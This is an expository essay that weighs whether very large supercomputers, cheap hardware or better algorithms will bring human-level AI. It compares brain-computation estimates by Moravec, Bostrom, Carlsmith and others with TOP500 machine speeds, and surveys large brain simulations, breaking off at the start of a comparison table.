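# Are supercomputers the route to human-level AI and the technological singularity?

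## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

One view is that access to very large computers determines when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) and then a "technological singularity" will arrive, and who will reach them first. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that cheap machines used by companies and ordinary researchers matter more, because the largest machines are too expensive to use for imitating people.

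Both sides assume that AI has lacked computing power, but a third group argues that it has lacked ideas and algorithms instead.

### Supercomputers and their two speeds

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time. A fast internal network connects its thousands of processors so that they can work on one problem. Governments and universities have mostly built supercomputers for scientific simulation, such as forecasting weather or modelling nuclear explosions. The usual measure of their speed is FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a machine does each second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. An exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s. Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

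The TOP500 list ranks the fastest machines twice a year by their score on the Linpack test, which the computer scientist Jack Dongarra introduced. Each machine solves a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, where "dense" means that nearly every unknown appears in nearly every equation. It splits the table of coefficients into two triangular tables (LU factorization), then solves for the unknowns one by one. This takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. A system of ten million equations would need about 6.7 × 10^20 operations. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that TOP500 (2026) ranked first in June at 2.198 exaflop/s, would finish in about five minutes. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* cautions that the score reflects performance on this one kind of problem and that no single number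 can capture a machine's overall performance.

The 64-bit rule makes the list a poor guide to AI. Bits are the space a machine gives each number, and 64 of them hold about sixteen significant digits, while 16 hold about three. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compare the difference to writing "$15,228,349,053.84" or "$15 billion". Shorter numbers need less memory and less work, so a chip can handle more of them per second. Simulations in physics or chemistry need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, as Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) explain in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, but machine learning works well enough at 32 bits and increasingly at fewer. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s, and by 2025 they seemed to be moving to 8-bit.

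Chip makers adapted their designs to customer demand. In *benchmarking mixed precision performance* (2021), an article from OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Dongarra attributed the special low-precision units on new chips to demand from the machine-learning community. Nvidia later even reduced 64-bit speed between its Hopper and Blackwell generations of chips.

A machine's rank can therefore change with the number format. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Linpack speeds, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In 8-bit arithmetic, Eagle's theoretical speed is nearly seven times Fugaku's, according to Pilz and colleagues, because Fugaku has no chips built for low precision. LineShine, which also has none, reached 7.92 exaflop/s but ranked only fourth on HPL-MxP, a companion test to Linpack that does most of the factorization in low-precision numbers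 and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy.

Even that test does not measure all machines on the same scale. Lockwood points out in *HPL MxP* that halving the precision of the main step roughly doubles the score for solving the same problem to the same accuracy. After 8-bit entries began to appear, the organisers set a minimum of 16 bits. Advertised figures are even harder to compare. R&D World called it "fundamentally misleading" to compare 42.5 exaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic, for Google's Ironwood chips, with 2 exaflop/s in 64-bit.

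Many of the largest AI machines never enter the TOP500 ranking. Entry is voluntary, and to enter, a company has to take its machine off paying work to run the Linpack benchmark and let competitors see how big it is. The November 2026 edition, summarised in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), has the same top ten as June's and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to new hardware going into AI data centres instead.

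"The largest computer in the world" can thus mean the largest traditional supercomputer or the largest AI supercomputer. AI supercomputers are large, tightly connected installations of AI chips, usually in commercial data centres. In their dataset, Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer if it is on one campus and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Commodity hardware, at the other end of the market, consists of chips and parts that manufacturers make in volume for many buyers, such as graphics cards for gaming.

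### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its parameters.

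Training and inference have different hardware bottlenecks. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so a slow network can hold up the work however fast the chips are. Inference speed often depends more on how quickly a chip can read parameters from its memory. Pilz and colleagues cite Nvidia's H20, which matches the company's H100 on some inference work with about a seventh of the raw computing power. A model that only a giant machine could train may run on a far smaller one, so "the machine on which human-level AI appears" could mean the machine that trains the model or the one that runs it.

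### Human-level AI and the singularity

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people do. The definition is imprecise because "people" might mean average adults or leading specialists, and a forecaster who doesn't specify which can leave the predicted date uncertain by years.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good set a much higher standard, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Each improvement in his argument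 comes from skill at design, but he did not say how much computing power that skill would take.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its best-known formulation. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the imminent creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would run much faster and people could no longer foresee its course. He called this a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" decades earlier, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Getting from human-level AI to a singularity is therefore a further step. Vinge discussed it only briefly, saying that if machines can equal people at all, he saw "little doubt" that more intelligent ones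 would follow shortly.

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems score at or near the top of many tests, and some of the people who build them think that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", though he described one continuing exponential curve with no tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has gone only as far as its "foothills". All three work for companies that sell AI. Whether any existing system is even human-level remains in dispute. Test scores cannot settle this, because tests consist of well-posed tasks with checkable answers, while the definition covers nearly everything that people do with their minds. For the singularity to have begun by Vinge's standard, machines of greater-than-human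 intelligence would also have to be driving progress.

### Why Vinge put hardware first

Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes intelligent, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, people joined closely to machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. All but the last depend on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and based on that trend he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same dates and judged that hardware was still improving as Moravec had projected.

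He wrote that it is probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence from machines until they match the brain's computing power. The one exception he allowed, which he thought farfetched, was a weaker machine that could do everything a person does, only slowly. He added that writing the software would probably involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and in that case intelligent machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

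Suppose, for example, that a program needs twenty years of experience to mature, as a person does, and that its designers must try a hundred versions before one works. Each trial takes twenty years on a machine as fast as a brain, but only about a week on one a thousand times faster, which can finish all hundred in two years. A machine that only matches the brain may therefore be fast enough to run a finished mind but far too slow for the research needed to create one.

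How far off that power was depended on the estimate of brain-equivalent compute, the computing speed needed to match a brain. Vinge reported that at a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992, a minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If that was right, Vinge thought, there might never be a singularity, because engineers would fail to automate hardware design and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

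### Three claims

The large-machine view is the claim that access to very large computers is the key technology for reaching human-level AI and the singularity. On this view, other things being equal, whoever has the largest machine gets there first, and the date depends on when that machine becomes large enough. Pilz and colleagues write that AI progress has relied on exponentially larger AI supercomputers. This supports the view but is a weaker claim, because past progress may have depended on large machines even if something else decides future progress.

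The cheap-hardware view holds that human-level AI will come mainly from low-cost computing used by businesses and ordinary researchers. Its key measure is price-performance, the amount of computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. According to a passage that Grace (2015) quotes, the largest machines would go to urgent problems that nothing else could solve.

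The economist Robin Hanson noticed an ambiguity in this. In a March 1998 comment, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) preserves, he asked whether progress follows the median researcher's computer or the largest computer any researcher can use. If it follows the median, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up AI by raising the median, even though it would presumably ruin the field. If it follows the largest, Moravec's premise begins to resemble the large-machine view.

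According to the software view, AI lacks the necessary ideas and algorithms, and hardware of either kind is secondary. The failure of early AI offers some support for this view, but it can also count as evidence for the other side. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, who helped to found the field in the 1950s, hoped to capture intelligence in programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Moravec, in the same exchange, called it a "giant mistake" to think that skimming off the conscious surface of thought would be enough. He was criticizing their method, but he added that the unconscious remainder takes trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

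### Four questions inside one dispute

People who argue about supercomputers and AI are often answering different questions. One is whether large machines are *necessary*. Let *C* be the number of operations that the best known method needs to produce a human-level system, *M* the number that the largest machine can supply in a few months, and *m* the number that an ordinary research budget buys in the same time. If *C* is greater than *M*, nobody can build the system. If *C* is between *m* and *M*, only the owners of very large machines can. Once *m* exceeds *C*, machine size no longer determines who can build it. *M* and *m* rise as chips improve, and *C* falls as researchers gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that they find methods which reach the same performance with less computation. The need for a large machine can therefore disappear from one decade to the next.

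Whether large machines are *sufficient* is a separate question, because *C* has no value until somebody has a method that works. If the method comes late, even *m* may already be far above what the method needs, a situation called a hardware overhang. Advocates of large machines can reply with Vinge's point about false starts. The search for a method also takes computing power, so the biggest machine may be the best place to look.

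A third question is whether the first human-level system will *appear* on a large machine. It might, even if a small machine would have been enough a few years later, because the owners of large machines would not have to wait. The answer also depends on what counts as one machine. Pilz and colleagues limit it to a single campus, yet they note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several. Vinge's networks would make the boundary even less clear, and in 2010 he added fine-grained systems of sensors and processors spread through the physical world, which have no large machine at their centre.

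Another question is who will own the system. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports TOP500's statement that five American cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Moravec could be right that the decisive hardware is in commercial hands but wrong that it is cheap.

"Cheap" can refer to the price per operation or the total price. Colossus, the AI supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion in March 2025 and a theoretical speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That comes to about $35 for each trillion operations per second, which is cheap per operation but very expensive in total. A gaming graphics card is cheap in both senses. Commercially owned machines can also be expensive. The Italian energy company Eni, for example, owns the sixth and eighth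 machines on the TOP500 list. Moravec's argument concerns total price, because it requires a machine that costs less than the person whose work it does, with a "brain" at about $1,000. Even that test is harder to apply to a large installation that runs thousands of copies of a model at once, because each copy accounts for only a small share of the total price.

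## How much computing power matches a human brain, and when machines reached it

Moravec's $1,000 "brain" and the large-machine view both depend on how fast a computer must be to do a person's work. Both sides have usually taken that speed from the human brain, but they have not agreed on a figure. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts' survey of published figures, found estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. A 1997 supercomputer could reach the lowest of these, and no existing machine comes near the highest. Most of the debate concerns figures between 10^14 and 10^18, which the fastest supercomputers passed between 2005 and 2022.

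### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose work engineers could already imitate. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina repeats these detections about ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

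Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible, so the check rules out only very inaccurate figures. Moravec also estimated that the brain holds 100 million megabytes, assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) stores one byte. That is one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the ratio that computers have had throughout their history.

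The choice of multiplier matters more than either check. By Moravec's counts, the brain has 100 billion neurons, 1,000 times as many as the retina. If he had scaled by neurons instead of volume, he would have got 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate. A given volume of retina holds about a hundred times as many neurons as the same volume of brain, so scaling by volume assumes that the brain's larger, more heavily wired cells each do more work, which may well be true but can't be established from the retina.

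Moravec also assumed very efficient software. His figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since a neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without modelling each cell. A machine of 10^14 instructions per second would therefore be enough to match a brain only if it ran such programs.

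### Counting the signals between neurons

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting its signals. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second, at 5 bits per signal, the brain handles 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second. Bostrom gave the result as 10^17 operations per second, in effect counting one operation for each bit.

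He considered this close to an upper limit because neurons often have to fire together in large groups to be detectable above background noise, and a computer would not need to copy that redundancy. His lower limit was Moravec's 10^14. He wrote that Moravec multiplied the work of one retinal neuron by the number of neurons in the brain, but with Moravec's published numbers that calculation gives 10^12. In a 2005 postscript, he reported some independent support for 10^14 from an estimate based on the early stages of hearing.

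In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the counting method with different inputs: 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 1996 Robert Freitas had assumed 10^10 neurons, 1,000 synapses each and 10 signals a second, and arrived at 10^14 bits per second, matching Moravec's number by Bostrom's method. Because this method multiplies its inputs, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. Changing Bostrom's signalling rate from 100 to 1 per second, for example, cuts his estimate a hundredfold. Two such estimates may agree only because they use similar inputs.

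### Copying a brain in more or less detail

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap covers whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough that the simulation behaves as the brain does. They instead estimated the computation needed at each level of biological detail. AI Impacts lists their figures for the three levels that participants in the two researchers' workshop found most plausible: 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

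At the first of these levels, the simulation tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of 10^15 connections. It updates each connection a thousand times a second, at ten operations per update. (Those factors multiply to 10^19, ten times the published total.) The second level divides the neurons into 10^15 small compartments and calculates the currents and voltages in each. At 1,000 operations per compartment and 10,000 steps a second, this takes 10^22 FLOP/s. The third adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments, which raises the total to 10^25 FLOP/s. A much cruder model, in which each unit stands for the average activity of a population of neurons, would need only 10^15 FLOP/s.

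These four figures, all from one study by two people, span ten orders of magnitude. They differ almost entirely because of how much biological detail each simulation includes. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom also extrapolated from Blue Brain, a project to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail, and got about 2 × 10^19 for the whole brain. He offered this as an upper bound on what intelligence requires, since a working copy of the brain would prove only that this much computation was enough.

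### Doing what a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks by any method, since a machine does not need to copy the brain to do a person's work. His examples include writing a program from a description within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of making the estimate.

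One way to estimate the computing power that matches a human brain is to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by this method plausible. Another way is to scale up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because it is unclear how much computation a full imitation of the retina needs and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. Estimates based on newer deep neural network models of retinal neurons are higher than Moravec's, but Carlsmith considered them even weaker evidence.

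Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP's worth of work in the brain erases at least one bit, matching it should take no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not think the argument was conclusive, because it depends on that assumption, but he found related arguments persuasive.

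The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used a supercomputer test that counts how many links in a large network a machine can follow each second, and estimated the brain's equivalent speed at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links a second. Supercomputers that reach those speeds perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The brain would too if it had the same balance between communication and arithmetic, but nobody knows whether it does.

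Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and he saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had already argued that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity, according to AI Impacts. He compared specialised AI programs with the parts of the brain that do comparable tasks to reach this estimate.

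Carlsmith warned that these are back-of-the-envelope numbers. Neuroscientists do not know what most of the brain's circuits do, which makes it hard to say what a model of them can leave out. As of 2020, no simulation of even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a wiring map published in the 1980s, behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. To test the field's methods, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, where they could observe and alter everything. They found patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processes information.

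Because so little is settled, experts' estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain depend heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Some start from simple models of neurons that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full complexity of the brain's cells, including chemical signals that spread between neurons and the possible role of non-neuronal cells, and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. The first group tends to give lower estimates, and neither group can yet show that the other is wrong.

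All of Carlsmith's figures also assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. A real computer may reach the required processing speed but have too little memory or move data too slowly.

### When machines passed each figure

Bostrom turned his limits into a forecast. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and he assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months. On that basis supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and his upper limit between 2015 and 2024. (The later pair of dates fits the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 better than 10^17.)

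Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, and Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10^17 in 2020. A shorter-range forecast was too optimistic. Bostrom wrote in 2000 that IBM expected to have a machine faster than 10^15 ready around 2005, but supercomputers did not reach that speed until 2008.

The table lists the main estimates and the first supercomputer to pass each one on the 64-bit Linpack test. The last column gives the theoretical speed of gaming graphics cards that cost between $1,000 and $2,500 at launch. Moravec's 1998 figure of $1,000 equals about $2,000 in 2025 money.

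| Operations per second | Estimate | First supercomputer | Graphics card, up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec; Bostrom's lower limit | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 2018 (16-bit), 2025 (32-bit) |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | Roadrunner, 2008 | 2025 (4-bit only) |
| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil | Tianhe-2, 2013 | Not reached |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper limit; top of Carlsmith's range | Summit, 2018 | Not reached |
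| 10^18 | Emulation, firing of each neuron | Frontier, 2022 | Not reached |
| 10^22 | Emulation, electrical detail | Not reached | Not reached |
| 10^25 | Emulation, chemical detail | Not reached | Not reached |

The columns are only roughly comparable, since Moravec counted instructions, Bostrom counted bits and Linpack measures FLOPs. The dates also depend on whether one uses measured or theoretical speed. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical speed of 1.25 × 10^17 in 2016 but a measured speed of 9.3 × 10^16, so by theoretical speed it passed 10^17 two years before Summit. Which machine is fastest in 2026 also depends on the measure used. LineShine has a measured speed of 2.2 × 10^18 and a theoretical speed of 2.7 × 10^18. The American machine El Capitan has a higher theoretical speed, 2.8 × 10^18, but a measured speed of only 1.8 × 10^18, according to Scientific American's *China’s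 LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*.

Number format makes a larger difference. A signal that carries 5 bits does not need arithmetic accurate to sixteen digits, so 64-bit scores probably understate how close a machine is to a brain. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*, El Capitan reaches 1.67 × 10^19 operations per second on the mixed-precision version of Linpack, about twice LineShine's speed. The AI supercomputer Colossus has a theoretical speed of 2 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 200 times what the first emulation level requires but only a fiftieth of what the second requires.

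Cheap machines reached Moravec's figure 13 to 20 years after supercomputers did, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, which went on sale in 2018 for $1,000 to $1,200, could perform about 1.1 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The first gaming card to reach Moravec's figure in 32-bit arithmetic was the RTX 5090, which cost $1,999 in January 2025. It is about four times faster at 16 bits than at 32, and reaches 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second at 4 bits. Moravec was therefore right that cheap machines would be fast enough in the 2020s.

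Moravec's prediction was much less accurate for memory. He estimated that matching a brain would take 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that, and even Blue Gene/L had only about a third, with some 32 terabytes. Neither machine matched a brain by his whole estimate, which includes memory as well as the better-known figure for processing speed.

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when $1 million would buy the 10^18 FLOP/s needed for their first emulation level. They gave 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. At the RTX 5090's launch price, enough cards to reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $5 million, not counting other hardware. The 2019 date was therefore too early, and 2042 looks too late if 16-bit arithmetic is good enough.

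Growth in the top speed of traditional supercomputers has slowed. Between the end of 1997 and Fugaku's debut in 2020, the top speed doubled about every 15 months, but from Fugaku to LineShine it doubled about every two and a half years. Extending the old trend is therefore not enough to predict when machines will reach the remaining estimates.

### What the absence of human-level AI after 2005 implies

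In 2005, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He wrote much the same in 2008. Nobody built a human-level system in the following decade either, although the top supercomputer became hundreds of times faster. Even if that estimate is high enough to match a brain, producing human-level AI takes more than a machine of that speed.

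Bostrom's case for human-level AI depended on neuroscientists learning the brain's basic principles as well as on faster hardware. In 1998, his "wild guess" was that this learning would take about fifteen years. The hardware arrived on schedule, but Carlsmith found in 2020 that scientists' understanding of how the brain processes information was still extremely limited. The software view would predict this outcome, though defenders of large machines have several replies.

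They can say that Moravec's figure was too low. Horst Simon, a supercomputing specialist at Berkeley Lab and an editor of the TOP500 list, made a related argument in a 2018 talk, *Supercomputing and Superintelligence*. He proposed using the progress of supercomputers to examine the gap between existing technology and the brain's capabilities, and judged that the gap was "still very large". The talk's abstract gives no number. In 2018 the fastest machine ran at more than a thousand times Moravec's figure and slightly above Bostrom's 10^17, so Simon must have been using a higher standard or thinking of more than speed.

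Five years earlier, he had given a higher standard in TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, saying that simulating a human brain in real time would need about 1 to 10 exaflop/s and 4 petabytes of memory. By that measure, Summit was 8 to 80 times too slow in 2018, a gap that supercomputers had often closed within a decade. Frontier reached the bottom of Simon's range in 2022, and LineShine is now within it. The gap in energy use has barely narrowed. Simon expected that the brain, which runs on 20 to 40 watts, would still be a million times more efficient than the supercomputers of 2020, and LineShine draws 42 million watts. That energy use makes a brain-scale machine expensive to run but does not prevent anyone from building one.

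It has become harder to argue that the estimate was too low, because machines have now passed the higher estimates as well. Someone who thinks that even 10^18 is too little must argue that the electrical or chemical detail of neurons matters, and Carlsmith put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. The timing of AI progress is weak evidence for a requirement of 10^17 or 10^18 over 10^14. The most capable AI systems appeared soon after supercomputers reached those higher speeds, but AI methods and training data also changed in those years.

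Another reply is that the machines were used for other work. IBM designed Blue Gene to study how proteins fold. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports that researchers have used LineShine to simulate 200 million silicon atoms and battery materials. Moravec had predicted that owners would reserve such machines for problems like these, and Bostrom warned that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for this much computing power than the owners of the best supercomputers. If so, the years after 2005 did not test whether a brain-speed machine is enough for human-level AI, because few people were using one to try to build it.

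This reply explains the first decade or so better than the years that followed. Bostrom's extra ten years had passed by 2018, when a gaming card first reached 10^14. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, a data-centre chip of similar speed, cost about $10,000, which most AI laboratories could afford. Many researchers have since had sole use of a machine as fast as Moravec's estimate, and none has shown a human-level system running on a single card. Too little memory may be part of the reason. The reply also implies that the date of human-level AI does not depend simply on how fast the largest machine is, since that machine may be used only for physics.

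The remaining reply, from Vinge, is that running a mind takes far less computation than finding one. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture. Training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Human learning suggests how large the difference could be for a whole mind. Twenty years of experience at 10^14 operations per second adds up to about 6 × 10^22 operations. For a single attempt with a learning method that already worked, Blue Gene/L would have needed nearly eight years to perform them, and LineShine would need about eight hours. If a brain performs 10^17 operations per second instead, Blue Gene/L would need almost 8,000 years and LineShine about eleven months.

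Moravec expected training an AI to take a much larger computer than running it. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, working through large sets of examples and passing on what they learned. At that ratio, a robot brain running at 10^14 operations per second needs a factory machine running at 10^17, and none existed until 2018. So even if Moravec's estimate for the brain was right, it is no surprise that nobody built human-level AI in 2005.

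This reply supports the large-machine view more than the other two do, because it identifies a task that the largest machines can do long before cheap ones can. It is also the hardest of the three to check, because the factor of 1,000 was Moravec's guess and the factor of a billion comes from one image classifier.

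## Simulating brains on supercomputers

If nobody knows how to program a computer as fast as the brain to think, researchers could try copying a brain instead. They would map the connections between its neurons, then simulate the neurons signaling to each other on a large enough computer. This is the most literal version of the view that a large enough machine will produce intelligence, because it requires measurements of the brain but no theory of how intelligence works. Some simulations now have as many neurons as the human brain, but none has shown anything like human thought.

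### What a simulation computes

Most of the largest simulations treat a neuron as a single point with a voltage *V*, which changes according to the equation

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*g*(*V* − *E*) + *I*

The voltage *V* leaks back towards a resting level *E* at a rate that depends on *g*, while the incoming current *I* pushes it away. *C* sets how quickly the voltage responds. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse called a spike, and its voltage drops to a reset value for a moment. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used this "leaky integrate-and-fire" model for 86 billion neurons, with four kinds of synapse whose currents fade at different speeds.

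The computer advances the network in steps, typically of 0.1 or 1 millisecond. In each step it updates every neuron's voltage, finds the neurons that have reached the threshold, and sends their spikes to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. Signals in a real brain take time to travel, so the program delays each spike by its own travel time. It then looks up the synapses where the spike arrives and adds their effects to the receiving neurons' currents. If the model includes plasticity, the process by which brains learn, the program also updates the strengths of the synapses.

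Simulating a human brain takes surprisingly little arithmetic. Updating 86 billion neurons 10,000 times a second, at perhaps ten operations per update, takes just under 10^16 FLOP/s, which Tianhe-2 exceeded in 2013. Yet Lu and colleagues' model needed at least 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory and communication.

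Memory is a problem because synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one. A 2013 simulation on Japan's K computer used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that make others more likely to fire). At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would fill 2.4 petabytes. Processors also spend much of their time waiting for data, because the neurons that a spike reaches are scattered across memory and each needs only a little arithmetic.

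Communication is a problem because spikes are tiny messages with many destinations. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message held 357 bytes and the average process sent messages to about 19,000 others. Network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending such messages one at a time would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way and used the biological delays to send spikes before they were due. The program still ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical 64-bit speed of the hardware it used. A machine's Linpack score is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can simulate a brain.

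### Blue Brain and the simulated cat

Henry Markram's Blue Brain project, which began in Switzerland in July 2005 with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, aimed for detail over size. According to Lu and colleagues, it simulated one column of rat cortex down to the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and drew mainly on data from 15,000 experiments. The project later simulated a larger part of the rodent cortex on the supercomputer Piz Daint. According to *CORTEX* (2024), that study investigated when neurons synchronize and how their shapes affect the network's activity.

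IBM focused on size, and in November 2009 its researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation larger than a cat's cerebral cortex, produced with Horst Simon and other colleagues. It ran on Dawn, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The synapses could change strength, and the team based much of the wiring on statistics from the cat's cortex. When the team stimulated the model, activity spread through it in a pattern that Modha (2009) called remarkably similar to recordings from real brains. However, the model had no catlike abilities, as Modha himself acknowledged.

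The work won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing, and Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to denounce it. eWeek quotes him as calling it "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". His main objection, according to Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), was that the model used "point neurons", without branches or detailed ion channels. Modha had already conceded that it was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain, and presented it as a scientific instrument.

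*When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) described the dispute as one over what it means to model a cat's brain. IBM had matched the number of parts but not the way they work together, so its simulation could fairly be called "cat-scale" but not a "cat brain". Markram's objection would apply equally to the later human-scale simulations, which also use point neurons. But nobody has shown that adding branches and ion channels would be enough to produce a cat's behaviour.

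### From the K computer to LineShine

The table compares five large simulations, using figures from Modha, RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), Lu and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues. The slowdown figure for the mouse model comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

| Year and machine | Model | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown against real time |
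|---|---|---|---|---|
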